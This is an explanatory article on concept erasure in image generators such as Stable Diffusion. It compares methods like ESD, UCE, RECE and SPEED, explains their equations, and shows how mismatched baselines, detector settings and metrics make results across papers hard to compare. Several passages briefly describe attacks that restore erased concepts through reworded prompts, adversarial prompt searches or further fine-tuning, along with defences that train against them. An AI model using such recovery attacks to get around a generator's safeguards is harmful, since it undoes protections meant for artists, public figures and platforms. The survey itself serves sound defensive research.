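# Novelty inflation and inconsistent baselines in applied AI safety research

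## What is concept erasure, and what would count as progress in it?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or how it is run, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or an actor's face. The field took shape around 2023 and grew quickly. By February 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) listed 26 methods. A new method usually comes with a table in which it beats earlier ones, but readers cannot work out from these tables which method is best.

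Three papers from November 2026 show why it is hard to rank concept erasure methods. All three use the same base model, Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available image generator from 2022 that is still the usual choice. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) claims the best known results on nudity and several other kinds of harmful image. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports erasure on a par with the best methods and better image quality than other methods that edit the model directly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, CeFlune, with 15 others and reports a favourable balance of erasure and quality. Each claim may well be true, but they don't give a ranking, because none of the papers compares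 its method with the other two new ones, and the only methods in all three comparisons are the older ESD, UCE and RECE.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to images in many small steps and trained a neural network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts, until a picture is left. To save computation, both training and generation work on compressed versions of images, and a decoder expands the generated result into pixels at the end.

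The prompt comes in through a text encoder, which turns the words into lists of numbers, and through the network's cross-attention layers, which link each region of the emerging picture to the words that bear on it. Generators then strengthen the prompt's influence with a trick called classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt *c* and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

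ε(guided) = ε(∅) + α · [ε(*c*) − ε(∅)], with α greater than 1

The bracket is roughly the direction from "any picture" to "a picture of a dog on a beach", and α sets how hard each step pushes that way. The same arithmetic can push in the opposite direction. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) built ESD on that idea by training the model further so that a concept's name steers the picture away from the concept.

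### Why remove a concept after training

The reasons for erasing a concept vary with the concept. Most services that host an image generator prohibit sexual images. Prompts for "art in the style of" a named painter produce imitations that may devalue the painter's own work, and by 2023 artists had sued over this. Celebrities have an interest in their likenesses and companies in their logos, which is why the benchmark in *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) covers both.

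One remedy is to leave the offending images out of the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this for explicit images, in a training run that took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Gandikota and colleagues then compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts for testing whether generators produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of a little under half, and users complained that picture quality had suffered. Filtering the output takes far less computation, and the first Stable Diffusion came with such a filter, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. ESD needs only 1,000 small training updates, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, so there is no separate filter to disable.

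Concept erasure overlaps with machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish the two by their starting point, since unlearning in the strict sense begins with identified training examples, while nobody can list the images from which a model learned what nudity looks like. In language model research, "concept erasure" also refers to a different task, removing a piece of information, such as a person's gender, from a model's internal representations of text.

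### Erase, preserve, resist recovery

Researchers now want an erasure method to remove the target concept, preserve everything else, and keep the concept erased even when someone tries to restore it.

The third aim came later than the others, and *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) still defines the task by the first two. Preservation is a matter of degree, because some concepts are closer to the target than others. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must stop generating Barack Obama but still generate Will Smith. They argue that existing methods can preserve general content, but that preserving close neighbours of the target remains an unsolved problem. Recovery also takes several forms. An attacker can reword the prompt, run an automated search for odd strings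 of words that still produce the concept, or train the model a little further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) finds that designers of erasure methods have paid little attention to further training, which need not be hostile, since people routinely retrain open models for their own purposes.

Li and colleagues combine the three aims into one formal problem. The goal is to find the modified model with the highest erasure rate, subject to one limit on how much its pictures of other concepts change and another on how often the most successful known attack works. This defines the task clearly but does not say where the limits should lie, and a method that wins under strict limits can lose under loose ones.

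### The common measures

Most papers score these aims with some selection from five measures.

| Measure | Aim | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on the target | Erasure | Share of images from target prompts that a pretrained classifier labels as the target | Lower |
| Detector count | Erasure | Number of images in which a detector finds, say, an exposed body part with confidence above a threshold | Lower |
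| CLIP score | Preservation | *w* · max(cos(*c*, *v*), 0), where *c* and *v* are numerical representations of the caption and the image | Higher |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Preservation | ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of image features in two sets of images | Lower |
| Attack success rate | Resistance to recovery | Share of attempts in which the model produces what its safeguards should prevent | Lower |

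The CLIP score is named after CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar representations. FID measures how closely the overall statistics of a batch of generated images match those of a reference batch, regardless of the individual prompts. Researchers usually draw prompts for both metrics from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions.

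An erasure score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed. Kim and Qi define "Erasure Success Rate" as the share of images in which the classifier still finds the target, so lower is better. Li and colleagues define "erasure rate" as the share in which the classifier does not find it, so higher is better. Studies also differ in how many of the classifier's guesses they count. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) counts only the first, while earlier studies often accepted any of the first five, and Li and colleagues count an artist's style as present if the artist is among the first ten. For nudity, Li and colleagues use NudeNet, an automatic detector of body parts, with a confidence threshold of 0.45 and a list of parts that includes feet, bellies and armpits. A shorter list or a higher threshold would make every method look better.

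Preservation scores vary between papers in the same way. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced the measure to grade image captions and set its multiplier, *w*, to 2.5 so that typical scores would spread out between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues multiply by 100 and use a different version of CLIP, which gives an ordinary picture a score of about 25. The EMMA benchmark computes FID against 40,504 COCO photographs. Chatthee and colleagues replace FID with a newer distance, CMMD, and compare the changed model's images with the base model's images instead of photographs.

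Even if every paper used the same evaluation, erasing a concept could conflict with preserving the rest of what the model can do. Li and colleagues tested methods on six concepts, using a model that scores 25.75 on CLIP for COCO captions before any erasure. SAeUron, a rival method, erased every concept in every image, but its CLIP score fell to 14.07, which means its images had little to do with their captions. CPE, another rival, kept the score at 25.82 but erased only 82 per cent on average, and 13 per cent for Van Gogh's style. A paper that reported only erasure rates would rank SAeUron first, although most users would prefer CPE for anything except erasing Van Gogh's style.

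### Novelty inflation and inconsistent baselines

A baseline is an existing or simple method that researchers compare a new one against. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, prompts and measures that anyone can use to test any method. When papers share neither, two problems can arise, and people easily confuse them.

Novelty inflation means presenting a contribution as more different from earlier work than it is. Baselines are inconsistent when papers on the same problem compare their methods against different alternatives, or against the same alternatives under different settings, so that nobody can combine their results.

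Suppose three teams try to erase Van Gogh's style from an image model. Team A trains the model to produce an ordinary painting whenever the prompt mentions him. "Painting" is then the anchor concept, which is what the model learns to produce in place of the target. After Team A tunes the method's strength, the style is gone from 90 of 100 test images. Team B does the same with "drawing" as the anchor and calls the result a new framework of semantic displacement. For comparison, it runs A's method with A's settings and prompts, and reports 91 successes to A's 90. Team C uses a different method, switching off a small part of the network, and describes it plainly. But it runs A's method at the default strength, on C's own prompts, and reports 85 successes to A's 70.

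Team B exaggerated the novelty of its method, but its experimental comparison is sound. A careful reader can detect the exaggeration by comparing B's method with A's, but rerunning the experiments would not reveal it. Team C made no inflated claims, but its results are inconsistent with A's. In C's table, C beats A by 15 points, yet A's own paper reports a score of 90, which is higher than any score C achieved. Because the published numbers can't establish which method is better, someone has to run both on the same test.

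Neither fault implies bad faith. C may have used A's default settings because no others were available. How much novelty to claim for a change is a matter of judgement, since a small change sometimes matters a great deal. If "drawing" had raised the score from 90 to 99, few people would object to the grand name.

### What evidence of progress would look like

Progress would be a gain over well-tuned rivals, on a valid test, that other people can obtain.

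Many methods have a strength setting that trades erasure against preservation, so a comparison at one setting per method partly reflects how the settings were chosen. Chatthee and colleagues handle this better than most. Where a rival method has such a setting, they vary it and plot the full trade-off curve, and they claim a gain only where their own curve lies beyond the others. They report gains for celebrities, art styles, and branded characters and products, but a tie with an earlier method called DUO for nudity. They also replaced an earlier study's test celebrities, three white men, with a more varied four, which makes the test better but means their numbers are no longer directly comparable with that study's.

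A test is valid if its score rises and falls with what it is meant to measure. Kil and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no nudity detector does not meet this standard, because it can label an image that has collapsed into noise as safe.

Other researchers can check a reported gain by reproduction or replication. A reproduction runs the published method again under its original settings to see whether the reported number returns. A replication tests the claim independently, possibly with new data, code or models, so it is a stricter test. Li and colleagues' results suggest how much a change of model can matter. They measured an erasure rate of 69 per cent for UCE on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but 35 per cent when they adapted it to Stable Diffusion 3, a later model with a different architecture. The unmodified model scores 31 per cent on that test because some of its images miss the concept. UCE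 may not carry over to the new architecture, or the adaptation may have been at fault, and a second team would need to test the method on Stable Diffusion 3 to find out.

The size of a gain also matters. On v1.4, CeFlune's average erasure rate is 96.83 per cent, against 96.33 for STEREO, its closest rival if SAeUron is set aside. With six concepts, 200 prompts for each and one image per prompt, that lead is six images out of 1,200. STEREO has the slightly higher CLIP score, 24.74 against 24.57. Li and colleagues can also point to CeFlune's resistance to attack, since attacks had a lower average success rate against it than against the other erasure methods they compared. But their table has no margins of error for the erasure rates, so readers cannot tell whether the six-image lead is due to chance differences in the random noise that each image starts from.

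## How different are the many concept erasure methods from one another?

CeFlune's 15 rivals are only part of the field. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) could still test every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they knew of up to 19 September of that year, and they examined all seven in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Two of these leave the weights unchanged and steer the picture during generation. Kim and Qi listed 26 methods in February 2025, of which 13 fine-tune the model, seven calculate new weights directly and six intervene during generation. Three months later, Xie and colleagues described about 65.

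The field did not more than double in those three months. Xie and colleagues included a broader range of methods, among them output filters such as the one that came with Stable Diffusion. The comparison by Li and colleagues does not cover every method, and on Stable Diffusion 3 it covers only 11 rivals. Still, the number of methods has grown several times over since 2023. The number of distinct ideas may have grown much less, because many later methods start from one of two 2023 designs, ESD and UCE.

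### ESD: training the prediction away from the target

ESD starts from a statement about probabilities. Let P\*(*x*) be the probability that the original model generates image *x*, and P\*(*c*|*x*) the probability that *x* shows the target concept *c*. Gandikota and colleagues look for a new model that generates an image less often the more clearly it shows the target:

P(*x*) ∝ P\*(*x*) / P\*(*c*|*x*)^η

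The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule replaces P\*(*c*|*x*) with P\*(*x*|*c*)P(*c*)/P\*(*x*). The next step is to take logarithms and then the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to *x* raises the probability fastest. P(*c*) does not depend on *x*, so it drops out:

∇log P(*x*) = ∇log P\*(*x*) − η[∇log P\*(*x*|*c*) − ∇log P\*(*x*)]

A diffusion model's noise prediction is this gradient with the sign reversed and a scaling factor, since removing noise moves a picture towards more probable images. The same relation therefore holds for noise predictions, and it gives the training goal:

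ε_θ(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) ← ε\*(*x*ₜ, *t*) − η[ε\*(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ε\*(*x*ₜ, *t*)]

Here *x*ₜ is a partly denoised picture at step *t*, ε\* is the frozen original model's prediction with or without the prompt *c*, and ε_θ is the prediction of the copy being trained, which has weights θ. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The right-hand side is the classifier-free guidance formula with −η in place of α.

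Suppose the original model predicts 2 for one number in the compressed picture without a prompt, and 5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the new model learns to predict 2 − (5 − 2) = −1 for "Van Gogh". With η = 0, it would learn to predict 2, as if the prompt were empty.

ESD needs no training images, because the model being trained generates the partly denoised images used in training. The ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers and suits erasing an artist's style, because its effect depends on the artist's name being in the prompt. The ESD-u version trains the other layers and suits erasing nudity, which has to disappear even when the prompt does not mention it.

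Ablating Concepts, a third method from 2023, has a different training goal: the model learns to predict for "grumpy cat" what the original model predicted for the anchor, "cat" (described in *Receler*, Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023).

### UCE: solving for new weights

UCE involves no gradual training. Each cross-attention layer has two matrices that act on a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. One produces a key, which determines where in the picture the word has influence, and the other produces a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each of these matrices with the matrix W that minimises

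Σ_E ‖W*cᵢ* − W₀*cᵢ*\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W*cⱼ* − W₀*cⱼ*‖²

W₀ is the original matrix. E is the set of targets, *cᵢ* is the embedding of a target, and *cᵢ*\* is the embedding of its anchor. P is the set of concepts to preserve, and *cⱼ* is the embedding of one of them. The first sum pulls each target's output towards the anchor's original output, and the second holds the preserved concepts where they were. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the answer in one step:

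W = W₀(Σ_E *cᵢ*\**cᵢ*ᵀ + Σ_P *cⱼcⱼ*ᵀ)(Σ_E *cᵢcᵢ*ᵀ + Σ_P *cⱼcⱼ*ᵀ)⁻¹

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a matrix.

In a toy example, each embedding has two numbers and W₀ leaves them unchanged. "Van Gogh" is (1, 0) and "painting" is (0, 1). "Painting" is both the anchor and the only preserved concept. The second bracket is then the identity matrix, and W has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Adding "Monet", at (0.6, 0.8), to the preserved concepts changes the rows of W to (0.18, 0.24) and (0.82, 0.76).

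| Concept | Desired output | Output if only "painting" is in P | Output if "Monet" is in P too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| Painting | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Monet | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.30, 1.10) |

The first edit erases Van Gogh completely but also removes what distinguished Monet from any other painting. The second halves the damage to Monet but leaves a trace of Van Gogh and slightly distorts "painting". With only two dimensions, an edit can't fully erase Van Gogh and also leave both Monet and "painting" unchanged.

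The conflict still appears in real embeddings, but later, because they have hundreds of dimensions. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. The CLIP score on everyday captions was 31.32 for the unmodified model, 30.08 after 100 erasures and 21.06 after 500.

### What later methods add

ESD and UCE are more similar than they look. Kim and Qi give one general formula for fine-tuning methods and another for closed-form methods, which solve for the new weights directly. Both formulas match the changed model's response to the target with the original model's response to an anchor. Fine-tuning methods do this at the network's output, and closed-form methods do it where the prompt enters the network. This description slightly oversimplifies ESD, which with η = 1 aims beyond the empty prompt rather than at it. Xie and colleagues omit the same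 detail when they restate ESD's loss without η.

Several later methods keep ESD's loss. Receler, by Huang and colleagues, uses it unchanged but trains an adapter, a small add-on module with 0.37 per cent as many parameters as the denoising network. It penalises the adapter for acting outside the part of the picture linked to the target word. It also alternates between searching for a prompt that brings the target back and training the adapter to resist that prompt. AdvUnlearn, as Xie and colleagues describe it, combines ESD's loss with a penalty for changing what the model produces for other prompts. It trains the text encoder and, like Receler, trains against adversarial prompts. Xie and colleagues also count SPM among the methods built directly on ESD's loss. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025), SPM adds a one-dimensional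 adapter and "latent anchoring", a way of protecting other concepts.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, change the anchor. (The "targets" of their title are anchors in the usual sense.) Their method, AGE, solves

min over θ, max over *a*: ‖ε_θ(*c*) − ε\*(*a*)‖² + λ‖ε_θ(*a*) − ε\*(*a*)‖²

where *a* is the anchor and λ weights the preservation term. The search favours an anchor that differs visibly from the target but that the erasure would disturb. An earlier method called EAP already ran this kind of search to decide which concepts to preserve, but it kept a fixed anchor in the first term.

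Later methods build on UCE. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that an edited model may still respond to some unusual embedding as the original model responded to the target. In the toy example, after the second edit, the embedding (−12.7, 13.7) produces almost exactly (1, 0), which was Van Gogh's original output. Their method, RECE, finds such embeddings by least squares, erases them with UCE's formula and repeats the process. It also penalises large embeddings, because erasing them damages unrelated concepts. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also repeats UCE's edit, but does so to produce a sparse matrix, one in which most entries are zero.

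MACE, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), has three stages. The first is a least-squares edit like UCE's, applied to the words around the target. The text encoder adds information from earlier words to each word's embedding, so in a prompt such as "an airplane over the sea", the embedding of "sea" contains information about the airplane. MACE therefore gives "sea" the keys and values it would have had if "sky" had replaced "airplane". The second stage trains a separate adapter for each target to reduce the attention that the target word receives in the relevant part of the image. Forget-Me-Not, one of the seven methods on the 2023 list, already minimised the same squared attention values, but did not restrict them to a region. The third stage merges the adapters, again by least squares.

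SPEED, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), turns UCE's preservation sum into a strict rule that the edit must not change the output for any preserved concept. In the toy example with only "painting" preserved, the first edit satisfies this rule. With "Monet" also preserved, no edit can erase Van Gogh without breaking it. SPEED therefore drops from the preservation list concepts that the erasure would barely disturb, and adds slightly altered copies of the rest.

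Two more methods depart further from the templates. ConceptPrune compares how much individual weights contribute with and without the target in the prompt, then switches off the weights most closely tied to the target. EraseAnything adapts ESD to Flux, a newer family of image generators. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) presents EraseAnything's equations, which include an ESD term rewritten for Flux, a term that suppresses attention to the target word, and two terms that protect unrelated concepts.

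### New mechanism, new combination or renamed variant?

One can sort these methods by ignoring their names, diagrams and stated inspirations, rewriting their equations in the notation of earlier methods, and seeing what differs. A method is a renamed variant if it differs only in a setting that a user of the earlier method could have chosen, such as another anchor word. It is a new combination if it joins or rearranges operations from earlier erasure methods. It has a new mechanism if it performs an operation that no earlier erasure method performed, even if researchers elsewhere in machine learning had already used it. These categories don't measure how well a method works.

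| Method | Starting point | Part changed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | ESD | Weights edited, preservation term, adversarial loop | New mechanism: the loop |
| SPM | ESD | Weights edited, preservation term | New combination |
| AdvUnlearn | ESD | Weights edited, preservation term, adversarial loop | New combination |
| EraseAnything | ESD | Base model, preservation term | New combination |
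| AGE | Anchor matching | Anchor | New combination |
| UCE's "moderation" | UCE | Anchor | Renamed variant |
| RECE | UCE | Adversarial loop | New combination |
| MACE | UCE | Weights edited | New combination |
| SPACE | UCE | Weights edited | New combination |
| SPEED | UCE | Preservation term | New mechanism: the strict constraint |
| ConceptPrune | Neither | Weights edited | New mechanism: pruning |

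The only renamed variant is in the UCE paper, which calls an edit "erasing" when the anchor is a word such as "art" and "moderation" when the anchor is the empty prompt. The paper states that the equation is the same in both cases. None of the later methods in the table is a pure renaming, and most are new combinations. These are prominent methods, not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the field.

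The classes also depend on what counts as new. SPEED's constraint comes from AlphaEdit, a method for editing language models, and Receler's loop adapts adversarial training, a long-established way of making classifiers more robust. If borrowed operations did not count as new, both methods would be classed as combinations. UCE would also be hard to classify, because it generalises TIME, an older method for changing a model's assumptions, such as that roses are red. TIME penalises any change to the matrix, whereas UCE lets the user list what to protect.

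New vocabulary can make a method look more or less original than its equations do. CeFlune borrows its terms from brain imaging. A linear layer is a "Unit Neuron", a prompt that names the concept puts the model in its "task state", and an empty prompt puts it in its "resting state". CeFlune compares each layer's responses with and without the concept, selects the layers that respond to it and retrains them. The comparison resembles ConceptPrune, and the selective retraining resembles SalUn, an earlier method that updates only the most influential weights. That would make CeFlune a new combination of earlier techniques.

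### What small changes can achieve

Some of these changes bring large gains. Gong and colleagues generated one image for each I2P prompt and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet found. The count was 646 for the unmodified model, 186 for UCE and 66 for RECE. The CLIP score fell only from 31.26 with UCE to 30.95 with RECE, and the RECE edit took three seconds. Although RECE's equations are mostly the same as UCE's, a user who wants to remove nudity has good reason to prefer RECE.

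The choice of anchor also affects the results, though it looks like a minor setting. Bui and colleagues erased objects from a set of 25, using seven anchors for each, and generated 500 images per object to see what else had changed. Synonyms preserved other objects best but erased the target worst. Unrelated words damaged other objects about as much as the empty prompt did. The best compromise was a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel for "English springer". This supports AGE's premise that it is worth searching for a good anchor, although a user could also choose a close relative by hand, without any new method.

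SPEED stands out when many concepts are erased at once. After Li, Wang and colleagues used it to erase 100 celebrities, a classifier recognised 100 other celebrities in 85.5 per cent of images, compared with 89.7 per cent before any erasure. The figure was 80.2 per cent with MACE and 20.9 per cent with UCE. SPEED took 5 seconds, MACE 1,736 and UCE 2.1. With UCE, the CLIP score on everyday captions also fell from 26.53 to 13.49, a much worse result than the UCE paper reported after erasing 100 artists. The two experiments used different kinds of concept and different lists of concepts to preserve, so it is unclear from them whether celebrities are harder to erase or UCE had a less favourable set-up.

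SPEED's strict constraint makes it a new mechanism but does not by itself explain the method's advantage. Li and colleagues also tested the constraint without their refinements, erasing Van Gogh and using FID to measure how far images in four other artists' styles shifted. The average was 50.4 with the bare constraint and 29.4 with the full method, and most of that gain came from choosing better concepts to protect. UCE averaged 44.5 in the same test, so it preserved the other styles better than the bare constraint did, though it removed less of Van Gogh.

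### New base models

A change of base model can force a method to change even when the idea behind it stays the same. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) explains that Flux replaces the U-Net network of early Stable Diffusion versions with a transformer, and uses a different text encoder and a generation process called flow matching. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the picture at each step, instead of the noise to remove, so ESD's loss has to be rewritten. A method designed around the older cross-attention layers has to be applied to different parts of the network. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) rules out MACE for autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece, because MACE depends on the diffusion process.

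Few concept erasure methods have been extended to newer image models. Li and colleagues checked whether 22 earlier methods had a published test or official code for each of five model families. Only five had either for Flux: ESD, UCE, EraseAnything, its successor EraseAnything++, and HiRM. Only RAZOR had either for Stable Diffusion 3.

It does not follow that Flux needs entirely new erasure methods. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares its own method, DVE, with three others on Flux, in ten tests that each erase three objects. DVE needs no training. As *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) explains, it computes the direction from the target to the anchor in the model's velocities, and corrects the picture's course only where it is heading towards the target. Averaged over the ten tests, the results are:

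| Method on Flux | Recognition of erased objects (lower is better) | Recognition of other objects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts (2023), adapted | 2% | 61% |
| ESD (2023), adapted | 23% | 69% |
| EraseAnything, designed for Flux | 21% | 55% |
| DVE | 3% | 72% |

DVE had the best balance of erasure and preservation in its own paper's test. But Ablating Concepts, a 2023 method adapted to Flux, beat EraseAnything, which was built for Flux, on both measures. ESD, also adapted to Flux, erased almost as well as EraseAnything and preserved more.

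## Which baselines do concept erasure papers compare against?

Published results on nudity contradict each other for Ablating Concepts, the 2023 method that did well on Flux. Lu and colleagues tested it for their March 2024 paper on MACE, and NudeNet found 838 exposed body parts in its images, compared with 743 for unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) reports 95 for the same method and 646 for the unmodified model. Both papers used the I2P prompts, the same base model and the same eight categories of body part, which include armpits, bellies and feet. Someone who saw only the MACE paper's results would think Ablating Concepts useless against nudity, while someone who saw only *OrthoEraser*'s would prefer it to ESD and UCE.

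Four more papers help show how such disagreements arise. *RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) extends erasure to associated concepts, such as a particular aircraft when the target is "airplane". *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the network's activations while it generates a picture. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCARE, which tries to keep harmless things that often appear alongside the target, such as people when the target is nudity. EBSG (Kil and colleagues) steers separate regions of a picture towards safe counterparts. Six papers cannot represent the whole field, so the counts below are illustrative.

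| Method and date | Rivals in its main nudity test | Base model and nudity prompts | Detector and threshold | Preservation metrics | Where the rivals' nudity scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE, March 2024 | ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, Forget-Me-Not, SLD, Selective Amnesia | v1.4; all 4,703 I2P prompts | NudeNet, 0.6; eight categories | FID, CLIP score | Rerun, except Selective Amnesia, marked as copied |
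| RealEra, October 2024 | The same six, plus MACE | v1.4; I2P | NudeNet, threshold not given; eight categories | CLIP score | All identical to those in MACE's table |
| ActErase, January 2026 | ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune, AdaVD, STEREO, TRCE | v1.5; all 4,703 I2P prompts, plus attacks | NudeNet, threshold not given; eight categories | FID, CLIP score | ESD and UCE identical to MACE's table; the rest apparently rerun |
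| OrthoEraser, March 2026 | ESD, UCE, Ablating Concepts, SLD, SPM, RECE, DuMo, SNCE | v1.4; I2P, plus attacks | NudeNet, threshold not given; eight categories | FID, CLIP score | SLD identical to MACE's table; UCE and RECE totals match the RECE paper |
| ReCARE, June 2026 | ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, SPM, MACE, RECE, AdvUnlearn, AGE, STEREO | v1.4; 88 I2P prompts with five images each, plus attacks; all 4,703 in an appendix | NudeNet, 0.75; four categories, or six in the appendix | FID, CLIP score, CARE score | Apparently rerun |
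| EBSG, November 2026 | ESD, UCE, RECE, SDD, SLD, SAFREE, Safe Denoiser, SGF | v1.4; 1,372 prompts from four attack benchmarks | Vision-language model with four labels | FID, CLIP score | Rerun and scored with the new evaluator |

The six papers compare against 21 rival methods in total, counting versions of one method as a single rival. Any two papers share between two and six of these rivals, with a median of three, and only MACE and RealEra share six. ESD and UCE are the only rivals that appear in all six papers, and they also appear in the HOSE and CeFlune papers of November 2026. Of the later papers here, only RealEra and ReCARE compare against MACE. Within the six papers, RealEra, ActErase, OrthoEraser and ReCARE are each tested only in the paper that introduced them.

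Results differ even on whether ESD or UCE does less damage to ordinary pictures. UCE has the better FID in the MACE and ActErase papers, while ESD has the better FID in the other three that report it. One reason is that the papers measure FID against different images. Lu and colleagues used COCO photographs, whereas Kil and colleagues used images from the unmodified model, so their FID measures how far erasure moved the model from its original output. This difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because ReCARE also used COCO and found a slight advantage for ESD.

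### The same rival with different scores

Raw counts of body parts depend heavily on the detector. Dividing each count by the unmodified model's count in the same table removes any difference that affects all methods equally.

| Method | Detections left, MACE paper | Detections left, OrthoEraser paper | Detections left, ReCARE appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 17% (ESD-u) or 42% (ESD-x) | 19% | 38% |
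| UCE | 24% | 29% | 34% |
| Ablating Concepts | 113% | 15% | not tested |
| Forget-Me-Not | 57% | not tested | 89% |
| MACE | 15% | not tested | 35% |
| SPM | not tested | 9% | 66% |
| RECE | not tested | 10% | 33% |

The first two columns have fairly similar figures for UCE, and for ESD if the OrthoEraser paper used ESD-u. Their figures for Ablating Concepts are completely different. SPM looks excellent in the OrthoEraser paper but poor in the ReCARE paper. A stricter detector that lowered every count by the same proportion would leave these percentages unchanged, so it cannot explain the gaps.

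The rivals' settings are a more likely cause in the largest cases. Anyone running Ablating Concepts must choose an anchor and decide which words to erase. Lu and colleagues erased "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" together. They ran each rival in the configuration its developers recommended, but a configuration recommended for removing a cat or a painter may work badly for nudity. If so, the figure of 113 per cent reflects the configuration more than the method. Checking this would require running Ablating Concepts on nudity with several anchors and publishing all the results.

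### A worked example: MACE, ESD and UCE

The MACE and ReCARE papers both test all 4,703 I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The MACE paper reports counts for eight categories of body part and the ReCARE paper for six. Five categories appear in both: buttocks, female breasts, male breasts, female genitalia and male genitalia. Adding up those five gives the following totals.

| Method | MACE paper, threshold 0.6 | ReCARE paper, threshold 0.75 |
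|---|---|---|
| MACE | 36 | 74 |
| ESD | 42 (ESD-u) or 144 (ESD-x) | 80 |
| UCE | 62 | 70 |
| Unmodified model | 362 | 209 |

RealEra's table contains the same numbers as the MACE paper, so the totals match. MACE appears to beat ESD, and ESD to beat UCE, in the first column, while UCE appears to come first in the second.

The reversal is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues list one baseline only as "ESD", without naming the variant. If they used ESD-x, ESD also ranks behind UCE in the MACE paper, and only UCE and MACE change order. Those two are four detections apart in the ReCARE paper. If detections were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two counts of that size by about 12, so the second column is better read as a tie among all three methods. A tie still conflicts with the MACE paper, where MACE's count is little more than half of UCE's.

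The threshold explains only part of the conflict, because raising it cannot increase a count from the same detector and images. Kim and colleagues used a higher threshold than the MACE paper, yet for the unmodified model they counted more instances of male genitalia (49 against 7) and slightly more buttocks (34 against 29). Their count of female breasts was lower (103 against 266). A different version of NudeNet is a plausible explanation for the increases, but both papers cite the detector by the same 2019 reference, which does not identify a version.

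The two rankings still differ without the odd category, male genitalia. The ReCARE totals become 46 for UCE and 51 for both MACE and ESD, while the MACE paper's totals become 29 for MACE, 40 for ESD-u and 58 for UCE.

For the unmodified model, the MACE paper reports a total of 743 and Shi and colleagues report 646, both across the same eight categories. Shi and colleagues count 83 fewer female breasts, 19 fewer armpits and 21 fewer feet, but 15 more buttocks and slightly more in each of the other four categories. A change of threshold alone doesn't explain these differences, because it would have moved every category in the same direction.

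Random seeds also matter, since each image starts from different noise. But the drop in detections of female breasts is about four times the typical chance variation for independent detections. This comparison somewhat overstates the case, because one image often contains several detections, so they are not fully independent. Publishing the seeds and the detector version would let others measure how much each contributes.

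### Which body parts count

The choice of categories can create a gain on its own. Liu and colleagues report that their method, RealEra, produces the least explicit content, with 93 detections in total compared with 111 for MACE. Bellies account for 13 of the 18 detections that separate them. RealEra has 27 detections of female breasts and genitalia combined, while MACE has 18. A platform that wanted to block nudity but allow swimwear would therefore have reason to prefer MACE.

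Kim and colleagues use a shorter list in their main test, which counts an image as explicit if the detector finds buttocks, female breasts, female genitalia or an anus with confidence above 0.75. The test excludes male genitalia, although they make up almost a quarter of the unmodified model's detections in the appendix. Many remain after several of the erasure methods, accounting for 29 of 80 detections with ESD and 15 of 20 with STEREO. Some of these may be false alarms, but a reader who relied on the main test would not know about them.

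### Numbers that travel between papers

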